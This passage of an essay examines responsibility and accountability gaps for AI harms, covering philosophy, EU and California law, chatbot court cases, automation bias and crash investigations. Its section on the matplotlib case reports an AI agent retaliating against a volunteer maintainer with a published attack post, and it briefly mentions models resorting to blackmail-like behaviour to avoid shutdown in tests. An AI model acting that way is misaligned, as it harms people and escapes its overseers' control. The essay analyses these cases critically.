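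Part of the disagreement is much older than machine learning. Oimann and Tollon explain that before P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), philosophers mostly assumed that people had to be responsible before others could properly hold them responsible. Strawson instead treated our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving as the basis of responsibility. On his view, it counts in Kiener's favour that we expect something from the driver. On the older view, the parents' demand might be natural but mistaken. Among the writers they surveyed, Oimann and Tollon found no one who both believed in the gap and put the practices first.

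### Blaming the company, or the machine

Matthias looks for a responsible individual and doesn't consider whether the company itself could be to blame. Suppose the lender's three directors agree to deploy a model only if it is accurate, fair and secure, and each director doubts a different one of these. If they vote on each point separately, each passes two to one. The lender then deploys a model that every director, deciding alone, would have rejected. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that many philosophers treat organisations as agents in their own right, and often as moral agents who can deserve blame, because procedures like this can produce decisions that no member supports.

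They also describe an argument by David Copp, who imagines an organisation that does something wrong although every member has a good excuse. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the organisation is. This assumes that somebody must be to blame, which is the point in dispute, and similar reasoning might make the lift blameworthy. The directors' vote gives better support for blaming the organisation, because the lender could have noticed that its voting procedure hid everyone's doubts, and it can change the procedure.

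Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, partly because people can hold AI systems themselves to account by sanctioning them and correcting their behaviour. This challenges the third premise, but correcting a model looks more like repairing it than blaming it. Retraining the lender's network might protect the next applicant, but the network can't justify itself to Ana or understand that it wronged her.

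### Living with a gap

It may be tolerable for nobody to be responsible for some harms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms if using them reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and allows no more failures than are technically unavoidable. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that it is unclear why responsibility gaps would be a problem at all.

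In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, as when two patients need the last ventilator. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor the guilt she would feel whichever patient she picked.

This is plausible for the ventilator, where more guilt would not produce a better choice, but less plausible for lending. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that when people can always avoid blame, they have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Somebody could have prevented most wrongful refusals by checking a file or testing a model, so most of them aren't tragic. A lender that never had to answer for them would have little reason to make those checks.

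### The agent that attacked a volunteer

A case from February 2026 is a fairly good test of Matthias's argument. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In his first post about the case, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he explains that the project was receiving so much poor code from AI tools that it required every contribution to involve a human who understood the changes.

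An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change that, by its own measurements, sped up one operation by 36%. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors. According to the agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (2026), it then searched his record, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and wrote a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy. It published the post and linked to it from the closed request. The log includes "Fight back" among the lessons learned.

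The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes much of the operator's statement. The operator called the project a social experiment and had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and blog frequently. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

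The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act with little supervision, and took its personality from a text file. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, to push back when it was right, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. But the file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared.

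The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the statement says "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not". Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. His earlier post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that an agent was running, but weaker evidence that nobody instructed it, since the operator could have messaged it at any time.

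### What the operator could have foreseen

If the operator directed the attack, or a human wrote it, there is no gap in responsibility to explain. Suppose instead that the agent acted alone, which Shambaugh considers most likely. The operator could not have predicted this particular post about him, and Shambaugh notes that such an attack had not happened before. But the operator knew that the agent would offer code to strangers, reply to them and publish posts nobody had checked. Some of those strangers were bound to reject the code, and anyone who had read the personality file could have guessed that the agent might react badly, at least in public.

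There had also been some warning from research. The Decoder compares the attack to Anthropic's internal tests, in which models resorted to behaviour resembling blackmail to avoid being shut down. The tests did not predict this case closely, because a rejected piece of code is a much smaller obstacle than a shutdown. Operators have less excuse now that another case has been reported. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote angry blog posts about volunteers who had blocked its work.

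The operator also had more control than Matthias's argument implies. The agent was already reporting comments, and the operator told it not to ask. Reading and approving each blog post would have taken a few minutes and would probably have stopped the attack. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, which protected their own personal data, but took no comparable care to protect the people the agent wrote about.

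This makes the operator indirectly to blame for the attack, in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's sense, even if the operator never wanted it. The operator is more directly to blame for what followed. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and, by Shambaugh's account, kept it running for six days after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator's eventual apology was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

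How much blame the operator deserves depends partly on who wrote the combative lines in the file. If the operator did, the attack was a fairly natural result of their instructions. If the agent added them, the operator's fault was letting it rewrite its instructions without checking the changes. That fault seems smaller, but it doesn't excuse the operator, because the file included an open invitation to make such changes.

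The agent later posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible. It argued that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. This is backwards, because the boss who gave no warning did less to prevent the harm. The agent also asked what an operator can do to an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions, but the operator could have switched it off. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against reading much into it. The agent had also published an apology to him, but the attack stayed online, which illustrates how little it means to hold such an agent to account unless a person will act on the result.

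Other people may also bear some responsibility. OpenClaw's developers arguably meet Kiener's conditions, because its default personality file already included permission for agents to rewrite it. The companies whose models the agent used have a better excuse, because the operator switched between several companies' models so that none of the companies could see everything the agent was doing.

Somebody deserves some blame on every account of the case, so it does not show the culpability gap that Matthias described. It shows a gap in active responsibility, because the operator apparently did not see protecting maintainers as part of running the experiment. It also shows a gap in moral accountability. The operator says they don't know why the agent wrote the post, and explaining it would require the history of the personality file, a full log of what the agent read, and the models it used.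 Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity and whatever the operator chose to release.

Even with a complete explanation of the attack, Shambaugh would not know who the operator is. Without the operator's name, no forum in Bovens's sense can question them or impose consequences. Shambaugh has called for rules that would let people trace an agent to its owner.

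## Can someone be held to account without an explanation?

Scott Shambaugh never learned why an AI agent attacked him, and its operator claims not to know either. A court might still be able to handle such a case, because the law has long made people pay damages for harms that nobody could fully explain. In Bovens's terms, the actor faces consequences even though its account of what happened is missing or incomplete.

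### Paying without being at fault

Someone who sues for compensation normally has to show that the defendant was careless, which is difficult when nobody can say what went wrong inside a learned system. Strict liability removes that requirement. The claimant still has to prove the harm and its cause, but the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Many legal systems apply strict liability to the keepers of dangerous animals.

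Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures someone, the employer has to pay, even if the employer wasn't careless. The rule doesn't apply neatly to software, because it requires a wrong by the employee, and a program isn't a person who can commit one.

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since the 1980s. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, extends it to software. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

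The directive would cover Matthias's robot dog, which learned to gallop and ran into a small child. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, as Matthias's manufacturers would claim. This defence fails if the defect is due to software still within the manufacturer's control, including software it can update. In deciding whether the dog was defective, the court must also consider the effect of the dog's ability to keep learning.

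The child's parents would still have to prove that the dog was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive helps them as follows:

1. Once the parents have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can require the manufacturer to present it in an easily understandable form.
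2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the dog was defective. It presumes the same if the dog broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
3. If the dog was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, the parents need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.
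5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The fourth step matters most when nobody can explain the outcome. Recital 48 of the directive gives the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. If nobody could work out why the dog galloped, the parents would lose without the presumption, but it lets them win if they can show that a defect is likely. Reports of other dogs that galloped at children might show this, but it would be harder to show from a single strange accident.

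One defence could revive Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and it might claim this about anything its system learned. The defence should fail if ordinary testing would have shown that the dog sometimes galloped near people, even if no test could have predicted this accident.

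The directive also deals with the problem of many hands. If several companies are liable, the parents can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave the companies to divide the cost.

None of this helps Ana, because the directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data, and for the losses that follow from these. It does not cover a refused loan. It also makes manufacturers liable, so a lender that bought its model and did not modify it would not be liable anyway. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Ana could seek compensation under the GDPR if the lender broke data protection law, for example by keeping somebody else's debt on her file, but she would first have to find out about the breach.

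### "The AI did it"

California has taken a more direct approach with AB 316, in force since January 2026. When someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes AB 316's author calling the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. The bill prevents a company from blaming its software, so a court always has a person or organisation to question, but it doesn't make them liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault.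 The defence of Matthias's lift manufacturer, that nobody could have predicted what the lift would do, would still be available in California because it doesn't blame the lift.

Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to give him. According to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ruled that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website.

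A German clinic made a more interesting argument in 2025, based on the lack of an explanation. The clinic offers cosmetic treatments, and its two directors are doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and, when asked more, gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sued to stop such claims.

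The clinic replied that the chatbot's answers were not the clinic's own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answer. It also said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no false titles.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic. Even if the chatbot did work autonomously, the clinic had chosen to use it and could set limits on its answers. After the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges acknowledged the "black-box problem" but said that it made no difference. They compared the chatbot to an online contract generator, whose output Germany's Federal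 Court of Justice had already attributed to the company behind it. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) points out that even correct programming does not protect a company under this ruling.

Sixteen days later, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, attributed AI-written summaries in Google's search results to Google. The summaries had linked a publisher to fraud and subscription traps. Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, but the court granted most of the injunction the publisher sought. According to ASIS International, the court also held that a notice telling users to check the answers was not enough to protect Google, which said it would appeal. The Hamm court allowed an appeal in its case.

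DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for what chatbots say on companies' own websites, though the firm knew of no similar American decision in June 2026. The German cases are limited evidence for this, because both courts issued injunctions, which don't require fault under German law. The clinic's filter proves that the clinic could prevent the false answers once it knew about them, but not that it should have foreseen them. Foreseeability would matter more if a patient claimed damages for negligence.

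Both cases were also easy in one respect, because the judges could see that the statements were false without knowing what had produced them. But if an employer's software rejected an applicant and she alleged discrimination, attributing the rejection to the employer would not settle whether her age or race had played a part.

How courts attribute a system's conduct could matter more as agents do more. Schneier on Security argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, like employees who sign contracts for a company. PYMNTS reports a law firm's prediction that courts will ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct. It also describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims against Workday, a software company, proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as the employer's agent. But if authorisation is the test, Ana's lender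 could say that it never authorised its agent to email her employer. The Hamm court instead treated the chatbot as a technical tool, which leaves less room for that excuse because courts don't ask whether a company authorised what its tools produced.

### A human signature

Requiring a person to approve a decision is another way to make sure that somebody answers for it. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which will apply this approach to dismissals and disciplinary decisions from July 2027. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that trade unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

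An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer has to corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

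The employee gets a written notice saying that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the result. The notice doesn't have to say why she lost her job. It has to give contact details for a person who can tell her more, but the act doesn't specify how much that person has to know. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

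The bill shrank as it was amended, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Earlier versions also covered the deactivation of workers' accounts, gave workers a copy of twelve months of their data and let them sue for damages. The final act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. HR Dive reports that the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements".

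The burden of proof is the act's strongest feature. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to document each review. The resulting records should at least show a regulator what the reviewer looked at.

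How much this protects employees depends on how often reviewers notice a system's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists assessed 50 mammograms after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
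|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These were trained people doing their usual work, and they could see the image themselves. If managers reviewing dismissals did no better than the best of these groups, they would leave more than half of the system's mistakes uncorrected, and each dismissed employee would be notified that a human had confirmed the decision.

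Reviewers can do better when they know things that the system doesn't. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault made the county's software display wrong risk scores. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They also had the caller's account and other records. This supports SB 947's requirement to look for corroborating evidence, but a manager who starts from the system's conclusion can probably find support for it in most personnel files.

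In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for it despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over.

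SB 947 penalizes the employer rather than the reviewer, which avoids the crudest version of this problem. But the company may still fire a manager who approved forty recommendations in an afternoon when one turns out to be wrong. A signature shows who should answer for a decision, but blaming that person is fair only if they had the time, information and power to say no.

### Proving that the lender followed its own rules

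Joshua Kroll and six co-authors proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that organisations prove they followed a stated procedure, without having to publish it or explain its results. Their proposal relies on cryptography. Ana's lender could use it roughly as follows:

1. Before it accepts applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string computed from the model and a secret random number. It reveals nothing about the model, but the lender can't later produce a different model that matches it.
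2. When Ana applies, the lender commits to the contents of her file in the same way.
3. Along with the decision, the lender publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This lets anyone check that the committed model, applied to the committed file, produces a refusal, without seeing the model or the file.
4. If a court or regulator wants to examine the model itself, it orders the lender to open the commitment. Everyone can then verify that this is the model that refused Ana.

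This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. The lender chose its rule before it knew who would apply, and it used the same rule for everyone. It couldn't have made an exception for Ana, switched to a harsher model after seeing her name or shown inspectors a harmless substitute. If the procedure includes random choices, the lender can commit to those in advance too, so that nobody can suspect it of redrawing until it liked the result. Kroll and colleagues apply this to the lottery the United States uses to award some of its visas.

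Such proofs can also answer some questions about how a computation ran. Ben's lender could in principle prove that the committed program stopped before it reached his credit history, while keeping the rest of the program secret. Altering Ben's inputs could never show where the program stopped.

These proofs used to be impractical for large models. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a mortgage decision, but not for each of the hundred steps an agent might take.

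The main weakness is that a lender can prove it followed a procedure even when the procedure is bad. If an applicant's file contains somebody else's debt, the proof will still show that the lender applied its model correctly to that debt. The proof also can't show that the model's criteria are fair. Kroll and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they want people to decide which properties a system must have before anyone builds it. The proof gives a forum a reliable account of what the lender did, so the forum can focus on whether those actions were justified.

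### Aspirin and sepsis alarms

The philosopher Alex John London doubts that explanations deserve the priority they often get. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand lithium. Careful testing justifies such treatments. Many treatments that made sense in theory, meanwhile, have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when our understanding of causes is poor, regulators should ask for good evidence that a system performs a specific task reliably, and shouldn't reject an accurate system for being opaque.

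This is a good reply to anyone who would choose a less accurate diagnosis because it came with an explanation. It also gives a regulator something to enforce, such as a maximum error rate.

London's argument supports testing a system's reliability independently, in the place where people use it, rather than trusting the seller's figures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients.

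Good results on past records can mislead too. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had relied on the prediction to send them home, some would have died. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read a simpler model trained on the same data. A trial that used the model to guide patients' care might also have revealed it, but only after harming some of them.

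Even if 95% of a lender's decisions are right, Ana also can't tell from that figure whether hers is. A patient who takes aspirin at least shares the doctor's aim and can stop taking it if it doesn't help. Ana's lender has its own interests, and she can't try its decision and then change her mind.

### Reconstructing one crash

Safety investigators try to explain single events. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash and published its findings in November 2019.

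| Seconds before impact | What the logs recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown again and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
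| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Much of what went wrong is clear from the logs. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was steadily crossing the road. The design did not allow for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber's engineers had added the delay to stop the car braking for false alarms, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. Uber later ran the recorded data through revised software, which it said would have started to brake about four seconds before the impact.

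Investigators also established, from a camera inside the car and a streaming service's records, that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

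The reconstruction didn't explain the learned part of the system. It showed that the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, but not what in the sensor data or the training had led to those labels. Investigators didn't need that explanation, because people had written the rules that let a changing label cause a fatal delay, and Uber could rewrite them. An agent built on a single language model may have few such rules to find. If its log shows that it read a rejected request and then wrote an attack, the log leaves out most of what matters, which is how the model got from one to the other.

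Investigations also depend on what a company discloses, because regulators can't ask about events they don't know happened. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the system had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to leave the lane. Cruise changed that response in all 950 of its cars. Its staff had learned from the logs within hours what had happened, but Cruise left the dragging out of what it first told federal regulators. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

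### Money without reasons

One objection to these arrangements is that the person affected may never learn why it happened. Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks of her death, and neither side disclosed the terms. The public explanation came from the NTSB twenty months after the crash, but the agency doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of suits for damages. Local prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's warning fits this case fairly well, although the NTSB thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

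Several institutions thus each supplied part of the accountability, and the one that found the explanation could not impose consequences. Defenders of this division can say that it works, because the family received money without having to prove anything about software, and engineers learned what to fix. Companies might also be less willing to share their logs with the NTSB if it could punish them.

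However, when a company settles early, everyone else loses the disclosure that a trial would have forced. If paying is cheaper than investigating, a company that cares only about money will keep paying. The $500 penalty under SB 947 is small enough to make this a real possibility, at least for an employer with few violations.

People in Ana's position face a more basic difficulty, because a wrongful refusal looks exactly like a rightful one. The lender never finds out whether Ana would have repaid, because it didn't lend her the money. By contrast, everyone could see that Herzberg was dead, and anyone could look up whether Dr. Rick was a specialist, so a court in such cases knows that something has gone wrong before it asks why. Even if the law required lenders to compensate everyone they wrongly refused, without proof of fault, Ana would still have to find the mistake. To do that, she would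 need her file and an account of which facts in it led to the refusal.
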